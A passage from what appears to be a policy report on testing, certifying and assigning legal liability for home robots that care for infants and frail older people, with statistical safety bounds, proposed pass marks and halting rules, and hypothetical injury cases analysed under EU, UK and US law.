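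To fill these gaps, the mock home needs an infant mannequin that crawls and another that can simulate a blocked airway by going silent. Older actors, coached by a dementia nurse, should refuse help, contradict themselves and lean on the robot. Carpets and cables should stay in place, unlike in the Hobbit trial.

Testers should also cause faults on purpose. In the elder household, they could cut the network during a call to the daughter or cover a camera while the robot carries a glass. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring recovery by how often, and how fast, a robot's fallback routine succeeds after an injected fault.

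Outsiders should write half of the test scenes and keep them secret from the maker, who would otherwise be tempted to train the robot on them.

### Three million clean hours

If a robot has worked for *N* hours without a serious event, that record limits how high its true rate of harm can be, though the rate probably isn't zero.

If serious events occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*). The 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance is only 5%. Setting e^(−*rN*) equal to 0.05 gives *rN* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*N* per hour.

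To show a rate below one serious event per million hours, a maker needs three million hours of operation without a serious event. With 1,000 robots working eight hours a day, that takes 375 days. If one event happens, the upper bound on the rate after *N* hours rises from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, and the same fleet needs another seven months.

The calculation also assumes that the homes are typical, that somebody notices every event and that the software stays the same. If the maker changes the models every month, each version runs for only about 240,000 hours, enough to show a rate below 12.5 per million hours.

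A supervised trial in which 20 households each use the robot 40 hours a week for 12 weeks provides 9,600 hours of use. Even if nothing serious happens in that time, the true rate could still be one serious event in 3,200 hours, or about one every 18 months in each household.

Staging dangerous events such as falls tests a robot much faster than waiting for them to happen. The over-90s in Fleming and Brayne's study fell roughly 275 times per million hours. A robot that detects all of 300 staged falls probably misses fewer than 1% of such falls. At the study's fall rate, it would miss fewer than three real falls per million hours. Showing this by waiting for real falls would take over a million hours, while staging 300 might take a fortnight. The results apply to real falls only if the actors fall, and lie on the floor afterwards, as older people do.

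Near misses are also useful, but they give stronger evidence that a robot is unsafe than that it is safe, because an update could eliminate harmless bumps without preventing the rare collision that breaks a hip.

### How safe is safe enough?

One serious event per million hours is less safe than it sounds when compared with the rates in ordinary life. The rates below are rough calculations. The figures for all ages use the US totals that Jindal and colleagues cite for 2023.

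| Event | Rate per million hours |
|---|---|
| A fall, people over 90 | About 275 |
| An hour or more on the floor after a fall, people over 90 | At least 40 |
| An injury, Americans of all ages | About 21 |
| A sleep-related death, American babies | About 0.11 |
| A preventable death, Americans of all ages | About 0.08 |

One serious event per million hours would mean 39 events a year if 100,000 families left a baby with the robot for 90 minutes every weekday. If the serious event is a baby's death, that is about nine times the rate of sleep-related infant deaths, most of which occur before ten months of age.

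Paid childcare is the other obvious comparison. In *Fatalities and the Organization of Child Care in the United States* (2005), Julia Wrigley and Joanna Dreby found that childcare was generally quite safe, and that centres were safer than care in private homes. The gap was widest for infants' deaths from violence. They attributed the centres' advantage mainly to staff being trained, supervised and working around other adults. A robot won't lose its temper after an hour of crying, but if it is alone with a baby, there is no adult nearby to step in, which seems to be what protects children in centres.

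For older people, the robot has to do better than leaving the person alone at home with an alarm pendant. Long waits on the floor after a fall are common enough for a trial to measure. At the rate seen in people over 90, a person would have about one such wait during weekday working hours every 12 years. If the robot halved that rate, a year-long trial would need about 550 households with the robot and 550 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is larger than the ATTILA trial of home technology for people with dementia, but quite feasible.

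Suppose the robot halves the long waits but also knocks a few people over. Total harm may still be lower with the robot, but someone who breaks a hip when it knocks them over may not be one of the people it rescued. The specification should therefore set one limit on total harm compared with the realistic alternative and a stricter limit on harm the robot itself causes.

The second limit is harder to demonstrate. If people like the 84-year-old have a 2% chance of breaking a hip each year, a plausible round figure, that is 2.3 breaks per million hours. Showing that the robot stays within a tenth of this rate would take 13 million hours without a break, or about four and a half years with 1,000 robots. No maker will wait that long before selling, so the assurance has to come mostly from the design, such as a light wheeled robot that can't push hard. Counting hours without a break then checks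 whether the design argument was right.

The maker shouldn't choose these limits, because it profits from lenient ones. A public body should set the ceiling after hearing from older people, carers and doctors, and publish its reasons. Below that ceiling, the 84-year-old can decide whether a drink at eleven o'clock is worth the remaining risk. A parent shouldn't be able to accept a higher rate on a baby's behalf.

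Requiring robots to be safer than human carers could delay their release and leave people who fall lying on the floor in the meantime. This is a fair objection to an injury limit near zero, but a weaker one to a limit that is only stricter than a single carer's, because one bad update can injure people in thousands of homes.

### A safety case for the elder household

A safety case joins these results to a precise claim. For the 84-year-old, the claim might be:

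> With this software version, the robot can be in the home on weekdays from 9 to 5, with a midday visit and the daughter 25 minutes away, and the person is in no more danger than with an alarm pendant alone.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot rarely injures anyone by touching them or falling | Tests of force, speed and power cuts | Fairly strong, because much of it is physics |
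| It leaves the home safe to walk through | Blocked routes and misplaced frames, counted in the mock home and supervised homes | Moderate |
| It keeps to its prohibitions | Tests on the real robot, backed by locks and hardware limits | Strong for the locks, moderate for the model |
| **Weakest link:** it notices when the person is in trouble | Staged falls and supervised homes | Weak, because actors can't reproduce a stroke or a slow infection |
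| Help arrives in time | Monthly test calls and timed journeys | Good for most falls, none for choking |
| The family keeps visiting and calling | Counts from before and after the robot arrived | Moderate, and it may fade |

This argument can hold even if its weakest claim, that the robot will notice emergencies, proves false. If the first three claims are true, the robot adds little danger. If the last is also true, the robot takes no protection away, so the person is about as safe as before even if it never notices an emergency.

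If the daughter cancels the pendant alarm or skips the midday visit because the robot is there, the person's safety comes to depend on the robot noticing trouble. The claim that it can do so has the least evidence behind it. The safety case should therefore name the pendant and the visit as conditions, and lapse if either stops.

A maker that wants to advertise that the robot makes people *safer* also needs to make the weak claim. The maker would struggle to do so with Google DeepMind's reasoning model, because the model's terms rule out safety-critical uses.

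People who write safety cases usually already believe the system is safe, so the independent reviewer should write the strongest case against the robot. The maker should have to answer it before a carer first leaves the robot alone with an infant or frail older person.

### Moving on, halting and testing again

The pass marks below are proposals for the elder household.

| To leave this stage | The robot needs |
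|---|---|
| Written scenarios | No wrong answer about a prohibition in 3,000 varied questions, which suggests an error rate below 0.1% |
| Simulation | No breach of a force, speed or distance limit in 10,000 simulated days |
| Mock home | A pass on every physical limit, no miss in 300 staged falls, and a safe state after every injected fault |
| Supervised homes | Twelve weeks in 20 homes with no serious event, no rescue that outside reviewers think prevented one, and at most one false urgent call per home each month |
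| Each length of absence | A clean month at 15 minutes, then at one hour, then at four, with the person still willing and the family visiting as before |

During the 15-minute absences, a researcher should wait outside the front door with a key. Once a four-hour absence has gone well, two of them with a visit in between cover the daughter's working day.

Each task needs its own score, because averages hide poor results on individual tasks. For someone who uses a walking frame, a robot's ability to pick objects up from the floor matters more than its ability to pick them up from a shelf. Utomo reports that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's action model succeeded 45.7% of the time from the floor, compared with 76.3% from a shelf.

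Halting rules are harder to write than pass marks. At the over-90s' rate, there would be about 11 falls a week across 1,000 households during the robot's hours. Nearly all of them would have happened anyway, so if every fall stopped the whole trial, it would never restart. A workable rule suspends absences in a household immediately after an injury, a missed emergency or a broken prohibition. If outside reviewers cannot rule out the robot as the cause within 48 hours, absences stop in every home running the same version.

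Halting means that an adult returns and the robot gives up its chores, though it can still call for help.

After an update, the robot should go back to the earliest stage that the change could affect. New wording for a reminder needs testing only against the written scenarios. A robot with a new action model has to repeat the simulation and mock-home tests. A new reasoning model affects nearly everything, so the robot starts again from the beginning and spends a few weeks in supervised homes before anyone leaves an infant or frail older person alone with it. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot software that covers upgrade safety, may eventually provide ready-made tests.

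Makers will be tempted to call every change minor, so an outside assessor should decide which changes are. Each new version should still go to a few homes first, and the maker should be able to restore the old one the same day. Urgent security fixes can't wait for weeks of testing, which is a good reason to keep the security software separate from the models.

Hours recorded with an earlier version count only towards claims about things the update can't have affected, such as how hard the motors can push. A maker that changes its models twice a year would gather six times as much evidence on each version as one that changes them every month. Care robots should therefore get new abilities later than robots that only do housework.

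## Applying product law, care regulation and liability

No law in the EU, the UK or the US yet obliges a maker to put a home robot through staged tests like these before selling it. In most cases the maker assesses its own product and then starts selling it. Regulators can intervene afterwards, and courts can make companies pay for injuries. New EU liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, and new EU machinery rules on 20 January 2027.

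### Is a home robot a machine or an appliance?

EU law sets more specific requirements for machinery than for household appliances, so a maker needs to know which of the two it is selling.

Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that robots normally count as machinery under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. The Regulation doesn't use the word "robot", but it defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, also says that humanoids are generally machinery. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the Chinese company AiMOGA obtained a machinery-safety certificate for its humanoid Mornine from the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland.

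But the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. Vacuum cleaners count as such appliances, and a maker could argue that a humanoid that vacuums does too. The exclusion seems a poor fit for a robot that can lift 70 kg and attempt almost any request. The European Commission's guide may settle the matter, but by October 2026 only draft chapters were available, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy.

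A maker would be wise to follow the Machinery Regulation either way, since the appliance rules cover machines that act on their own in less detail. The history of appliance standards is another reason for caution. According to ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, the first generation of these standards was based on the assumption that young, elderly or disabled people would use appliances only under supervision. A robot standard based on the same assumption would be useless in both of our households.

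### What the Machinery Regulation demands

Makers must consider foreseeable misuse and design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. Warnings are the last resort, as in Guide 50. A maker who expects parents to ask a robot to babysit therefore can't rely on a warning in the manual. The obvious way to comply is to have the robot refuse.

Several other requirements in the European Union's Regulation bear on care.

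| Requirement | Consequence for a care robot |
|---|---|
| Losing power or the network must not create a hazard | It can't depend on a distant server to reach a safe state |
| Nothing the machine is holding may fall when that happens | It needs a grip that survives a power cut |
| The machine must be stable enough not to overturn | Two-legged robots are hard to justify near a baby |
| The maker must address psychological stress from contact with the machine | A robot that frightens someone with dementia is a safety problem |
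| Where relevant, an autonomous machine must explain to its operator what it is going to do and why | It should announce that it is leaving its charger |

If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the maker must instead come as close as it can. The maker of a two-legged robot may rely on this exception for the stability requirement, but a regulator could answer that wheeled robots already exist.

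The hardest requirement for a general-purpose robot to meet is that it must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". 1X advertises close to the opposite, a robot that can turn any prompt into new actions. Mahler notes that users typically choose a robot's tasks and where it works, and that a software update or fitting a new hand may widen both. He leaves the problem to future standards. The specification's list of permitted tasks would be a straightforward way to comply.

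This last rule covers machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, a term the Regulation leaves vague. The term clearly includes a robot that keeps learning in the home, but a maker could argue that it excludes a robot whose models are trained before sale and change only through updates.

### Who checks the maker's work

For most machines, the maker assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which allows sale throughout the EU. Some listed categories must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Home robots are not listed as a category of their own.

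According to the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, outside assessment is required for some categories, including self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. For others, including devices that detect people, makers may do the assessment themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, the official technical standards that give a presumption of compliance.

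A robot that relied on a learning model to notice a crawling baby and stop would probably need to be assessed by a notified body. But the body would assess only that system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). It could approve the baby detector without considering whether the robot was too heavy to be safe near a baby. Another sheet, on emissions data, states that sales literature isn't part of the file these bodies examine, so they might not see a picture of the robot beside a cot.

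Makers can avoid this assessment by using conventional controllers for safety functions. This incentive is mostly good, because conventional controllers are easier to verify. But it also means nobody outside the company has to examine the robot, so a buyer who wants an independent review of the safety case has to ask for one.

### The AI Act's later dates

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management and human oversight. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

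The amendment also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these must reflect the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Until then, the existing safety requirements apply in full, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet.

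Many home robots may never count as high-risk. To qualify, the AI must be a safety component or itself a regulated product. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that software which only makes a product more convenient generally isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A housekeeping robot's planner might well be a safety component, because its failure could put a hot pan on the floor. But the product must also require outside assessment for health or safety reasons, and most makers can avoid that assessment.

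The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so a robot that infers distress from someone's face or voice may have to comply from the earlier date, December 2027, however the rest of the robot is classified. The dressing rule about a "highly distressed" user would depend on such a feature.

### General product safety law in Europe and the US

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied in the EU since December 2024, covers consumer products and risks that more specific laws leave out. It requires makers to consider children, older people and people with disabilities. According to ProductIP's *Child appealing electrical appliances*, a product that appeals to children must be safe for them even if it isn't a toy. This requirement would probably apply to a robot with a friendly face and a soft knitted suit, since it is likely to appeal to a ten-month-old.

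The UK has its own machinery and product-safety rules. According to *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government consulted in 2025 on recognising the EU's new machinery requirements or introducing equivalent ones.

In the US, the CPSC doesn't approve home robots before sale. It can set mandatory standards, ban products and seek recalls, and it has set mandatory standards for bath seats and baby walkers. The drownings in the bath-seat study began in 1983, but the mandatory rule came in 2010. If a rule for a robot sold this year took as long, it would arrive in the 2050s.

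US law requires independent testing of many products designed primarily for children aged 12 or under. A general-purpose robot falls outside this group, and its maker can keep it outside by never mentioning babies. Unfortunately, this gives makers a reason to stay silent, because one that openly tested its robot around infants and described the results might look more like the seller of a children's product than a competitor that did no such testing would.

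### When a monitor becomes a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other purposes. The FDA applied this definition to Owlet's sock.

A robot's report that a baby is crying probably doesn't count as medical, because anybody in the room could hear the same thing. Nor, probably, does a reminder to take a tablet at noon. Reporting that the baby's oxygen is low or changing the dose of a medicine probably does count. Fall alerts and cameras that watch a baby's breathing are harder to classify, and the answer depends heavily on what the maker promises. EU and UK law also start from the maker's intended purpose, including what its advertising claims.

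A maker can therefore avoid medical regulation by promising less, without making the function any safer. Parents may still rely on a breathing monitor sold for "peace of mind", even though nobody had to show that it works. The specification should require the same evidence for the function whether or not a medical regulator asks for it.

### Do care regulators have a say?

Childcare and adult-care regulators have almost no power over a robot that a family buys for its own home, because the laws they enforce regulate people and organisations that provide care.

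In England, Ofsted registers nurseries and childminders, but a nanny who works in the child's own home doesn't have to register. Similarly, most US states license childcare centres and carers who look after children in the carer's home, but not nannies who work in the family's home. A robot looking after a child at home is even further outside these rules.

England's Care Quality Commission regulates organisations that provide personal care. This includes physical help with washing, dressing, eating or drinking, as well as prompting and supervising someone who can't decide to do these things without that support. If a robot's remote operator regularly prompted and supervised a person with more advanced dementia at meals, the company employing the operator might be providing personal care, so it should ask the regulator before starting.

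Parents who use a robot are still subject to the general law on child neglect. English law sets no minimum age for leaving a child alone, but a parent commits an offence by wilfully neglecting or abandoning a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury. US states have comparable laws. A robot does not count as a babysitter under any of these laws, so a parent who left a ten-month-old with one would be taking a serious legal risk as well as risking harm to the child.

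A nursery has to meet staffing ratios and accept inspections, but a company could put robots in 10,000 private homes to look after infants without any childcare inspection. Inspecting every home would be intrusive and impractical, so regulators could instead have care experts and engineers assess a robot model's care functions together and approve them once, before sale.

### Updates, incident reports and recalls

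The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to provide easily accessible information at any time about which safety software it has. The daughter should therefore be able to check whether her parent's robot is running the version that the safety case covers.

Baker McKenzie (2025), another law firm, notes that the Regulation now defines "substantial modification" and that those who modify machinery will have to assess the risks. The definition concerns changes that the maker didn't foresee or plan, so it is better suited to a repair shop installing stronger arms than to a maker sending out planned monthly updates. The maker must still keep the product safe, but the Regulation doesn't set out which tests to repeat after an update, so the specification must list them.

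The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. From December 2027 they must also provide security updates for the product's expected lifetime, according to Osborne Clarke.

In the EU, the maker must also notify the authorities without undue delay if its product causes an accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health. In the US, the maker must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But if an 84-year-old trips over a rug and the robot doesn't notice, the maker may say that the rug caused the accident. A specification should require makers to report emergencies that the robot missed, or the public figures will leave out harm from a robot's failure to act.

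EU authorities can order the recall of a product that presents a risk, even if it meets every requirement. The CPSC can order one only after a formal hearing, so it usually negotiates with the company. With a connected robot, either could ask the maker to switch off one function the same day. If a frail person depends on that function, the recall plan should include a visit from a human or a replacement device before the switch-off.

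### The EU's new liability rules

Most developed countries impose some form of strict liability for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult when the product is a robot that uses a neural network.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is meant to make it easier. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own law, so some details will differ.

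Software now counts as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. The supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the robot's maker, even if the component is a model running on a remote server. The injured person may claim the full amount from any liable company, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, its foreseeable use, its ability to learn and the specific needs of the group it is meant for. If a maker sells a robot for frail older people, it can't defend a hard bump by saying that a healthy adult would have been unhurt. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to do so.

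Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

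The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although some countries may remove this defence. The company could raise the defence if a new model behaved strangely, but it would fail if a robot fell on a baby, because falling is a well-known risk with robots.

### American and British claims

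In the US, liability depends on state law. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Some also ask what ordinary consumers would expect. A lawyer for an injured baby would ask why the maker didn't build a wheeled robot, or one that sits down before a baby comes near.

A second kind of claim is that the maker failed to give adequate warnings. Warnings work less well as a defence, because under the American Law Institute's widely used summary of product law, a warning generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design if a safer one was reasonable. Records of parents ignoring warnings about bath seats would help the baby's lawyer.

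US law is less settled than EU law on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go ahead, but other courts have treated software as a service. A robot is clearly a product, so the question matters most for claims against the company that supplied the robot's AI model.

The third kind of claim is against the parent for negligent supervision, and states treat it differently. California judges parents by what a reasonably prudent parent would do, while New York doesn't let children sue their parents for poor supervision. In some states a jury can also blame the parent for part of the injury and reduce what the maker pays, so the baby receives less money because of the parent's mistake.

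Under the new EU Directive, by contrast, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the company owes the injured person, although the company may be able to recover some of it from that third party. A parent would normally count as a third party to the baby's claim. This seems fairer, since a ten-month-old had no choice about being left with the robot.

The UK isn't bound by the Directive. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes strict liability, but has no provisions specific to AI or software. Osborne Clarke reported in March 2026 that the Law Commission was reviewing product liability and might recommend reforms like the EU's. For now, an injured person in England would have a clear basis under the Act for a claim against the robot's maker, but a less certain one against a company that supplied only an AI model.

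### Contracts that push the risk along

Each company in the supply chain can try to pass responsibility to the next. The model supplier can restrict how the robot maker uses its model, and the maker can limit its liability to the buyer. The buyer is then left with a robot that no company has promised is safe to leave with an infant or a frail older person.

Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use, for example, extends to work where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property, which taken literally covers almost any robot strong enough to carry a saucepan. The clause may help Google DeepMind recover money from a maker that ignored it, but it doesn't bind a baby, who never agreed to it. At most, it is evidence that the maker used a component for something its supplier had ruled out. A court might also question whether a supplier of robotics models expected its customers to avoid all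 such work.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) say that NEO is for "personal, domestic use only" and limit 1X's total liability to the deposit, which was $200 at launch. The limit covers every kind of claim, including negligence, as far as the law permits. Buyers accept separate terms of sale when they complete their purchase, and those matter more once the robot is in the house.

1X's pre-order terms don't mention children. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) clearly state, in capitals, that its four-legged robot isn't intended for homes or for use near children, except as its documentation provides. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), published the same day as 1X's terms, called NEO the "safest" humanoid on earth. A parent is more likely to remember that claim than the statement in the terms that product information on the website is only a general illustration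 and no warranty.

A cap like this would not be enforceable against an injured child in the EU, because the Directive forbids companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract. In the UK, the 1987 Act does the same for defective products, and consumer law prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

The cap would very probably fail in the US too. Courts there generally don't let the seller of a new product use a disclaimer to escape liability for injuring someone, and the child never signed the contract. 1X's terms are governed by Californian law overall but limit the cap to what New Jersey law allows. In 2006 New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a mother had signed before her son broke his leg at a skate park, but it did enforce her agreement to send the dispute to private arbitration. An arbitration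 clause could keep a robot injury out of court and out of the news, so anyone reviewing a specification should check the terms of sale for one.

These clauses can still cap claims for things like a broken vase, discourage families from calling a lawyer, and determine which company ultimately pays. Osborne Clarke advises companies to allocate responsibilities clearly in their contracts, which is sensible as long as disputes between the companies don't delay compensation for the injured person.

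### A robot falls on the baby

Suppose a parent asks a two-legged robot to watch a baby for 90 minutes, and the robot accepts the task. The baby wakes from a nap on the play mat. A remote operator helping the robot fold laundry sees the baby on the screen and assumes the parent is in the next room. The baby pulls itself up on the robot's leg. The robot's reasoning model, supplied by another company, doesn't detect this. The robot takes a step, falls and breaks the baby's thigh bone.

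The **maker** is in the weakest position. It could foresee that someone would ask the robot to babysit, yet the robot accepted the request. The robot was also standing when it should have been sitting. In the EU, these failures probably breach the rule on preventing dangerous misuse, which would trigger the presumption of a defect, and in the US the alternative design is obvious.

The model supplier will say that it forbade this use and that the maker should have added a separate sensor. That argument is decent if the model is known to miss people occasionally, but weaker if it failed in good light at a task the supplier had advertised. Under the Directive, a component supplier is not liable if the fault lay in the design of the whole product, as much of it did here.

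The **remote-operation company** is responsible for its operator's actions. The baby's lawyer would have to prove negligence, because a human mistake isn't a product defect. This shouldn't be hard, since the operator controlled the robot, saw a baby and didn't check for an adult. If the maker employs the operators itself, as 1X does, one company is responsible for both the robot and the operator.

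The parent left a ten-month-old without an adult and may face a neglect investigation. But suing the parent would rarely help the baby, because household insurance often excludes injuries to members of the household, and the family would then have to pay the damages itself.

In Europe, the baby would probably recover everything from the maker. In the US, the result could depend on which state the family lives in. The parent shouldn't handle the claim alone, because their interests conflict with the baby's.

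### A fall that nobody notices

In the other household, the 84-year-old trips in the bedroom at 10:00 and breaks a hip. At 10:20 the robot mistakes a coat on the armchair for the person, and the app reports that they are sitting comfortably. The daughter cancelled the alarm pendant in March and no longer arranges a midday visit. She finds her parent at 17:00 with pressure sores and kidney damage.

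The robot didn't cause the fall, so the claim against its maker is for the extra hours on the floor, not the broken hip. If the robot had detected the fall at its 10:20 check, the daughter could have arrived by about 10:50, so the missed detection accounts for roughly six of the seven hours. Doctors would have to estimate how much of the harm happened in that time.

| Party | Case against it | Its best answer |
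|---|---|---|
| Maker | It sold a robot that checks on people, and the robot reported someone safe who was on the floor | It promised housekeeping, or told the family to keep the pendant |
| Model supplier | Its model mistook a coat for a person | It forbade safety-critical use, and one camera should never have been the only check |
| Remote-operation company | It failed to respond, if the robot or the family asked for help | Nobody called, and it never promised to watch continuously |
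| Daughter | She removed two protections after taking on her parent's care | The app misled her, and the maker encouraged her to rely on it |

The maker's advertising could decide this case. If it advertised fall detection, preventing harm was part of the robot's purpose, and its failure to do so counts towards a defect under the Directive. If it advertised only housekeeping, it can argue that the robot was never meant to notice falls. US law doesn't usually require strangers to rescue people, but a company that offers to watch over someone can be liable if that person is harmed because they relied on the offer. The cancelled pendant would be good evidence of reliance.

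The app's message at 10:20 makes the maker's position worse. If the message had instead been "I haven't seen your parent since 9:40", the daughter would have rung, even though the robot would have detected no more than it did.

This person's claim is still harder than the baby's, because the family has to prove what would have happened if the robot had worked, and most of the evidence is on the maker's servers. A daughter who feels guilty about the pendant may never make a claim.

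### Who should pay?

Strict liability is best placed on the maker, which controls the design and can spread the cost of rare injuries over every robot it sells. A baby's family can't investigate a neural network to prove that the maker was at fault. Some makers would probably raise prices or refuse to sell to frail people, who may need the robots most, if they had to pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. This is the usual objection, but without strict liability the people who are injured would bear those costs themselves and so subsidise everybody else's robot.

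Strict liability also does nothing for an injured person if the maker has gone bankrupt, which is a real danger with start-ups. Compulsory insurance would help, and Britain's 2018 law on automated vehicles is a useful model. Under that law, the insurer pays the victim of a crash first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. For robots, the policy should cover people in the owner's household, because the robot is most likely to hurt them.

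The difficulty is pricing the insurance. Suppose a serious injury costs an average of $1 million. A robot that works 40 hours a week and causes one such injury per million hours would cost an insurer about $2,080 a year, roughly a third of NEO's subscription price. But a maker with only 9,600 trial hours without a serious injury can't rule out a rate of one every 3,200 hours, which would cost the insurer $650,000 a year. No insurer would charge that, and many would refuse cover until the maker had better data. This would delay sales, perhaps for years, and give makers a strong reason to publish their test results.

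Fault-based rules, which make people pay only if they were careless, are right for operators and caregivers. A daughter who followed the instructions but was misled by the app shouldn't lose her savings, and an operator who ignored a baby shouldn't be able to blame the software. Fault is a poor basis for claims against the maker, because the injured person would have to find the careless decision among those made by hundreds of engineers. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

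All of these rules work better when robots keep logs. The Machinery Regulation already requires some machines to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It also requires records of software versions to be kept for five years. But both sets of records are solely for showing regulators that the machine complies. Mahler notes that accident investigators may have trouble getting access to them, although other laws may require disclosure. The new liability Directive is one such law.

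One year is too short a time to keep records, because a maker could then legally delete the record of a baby's injury before the family had found a lawyer. Under the Directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. In England, a child can usually bring a negligence claim until the age of 21.

The argument against longer storage is privacy. A care robot's records show someone undressing, forgetting names and quarrelling with a daughter, and Mahler points out that EU data-protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data. A family might reasonably prefer a robot that forgets. The specification can meet both concerns by deleting ordinary days quickly and keeping the ones that matter:

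> The robot deletes video after seven days. After an injury, a missed emergency or a call to the emergency services, it locks the records from the previous 24 hours, including software versions and any remote operator's commands. An organisation independent of the maker stores them until the time limit for a claim passes, and gives a copy to the injured person or their representative within 14 days of a request.

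Seven days may be too short for a family that notices a bruise late, so the person or a caregiver should be able to lock the records too. If the caregiver is suspected of causing the bruise, the trained reviewer outside the family needs the same power.
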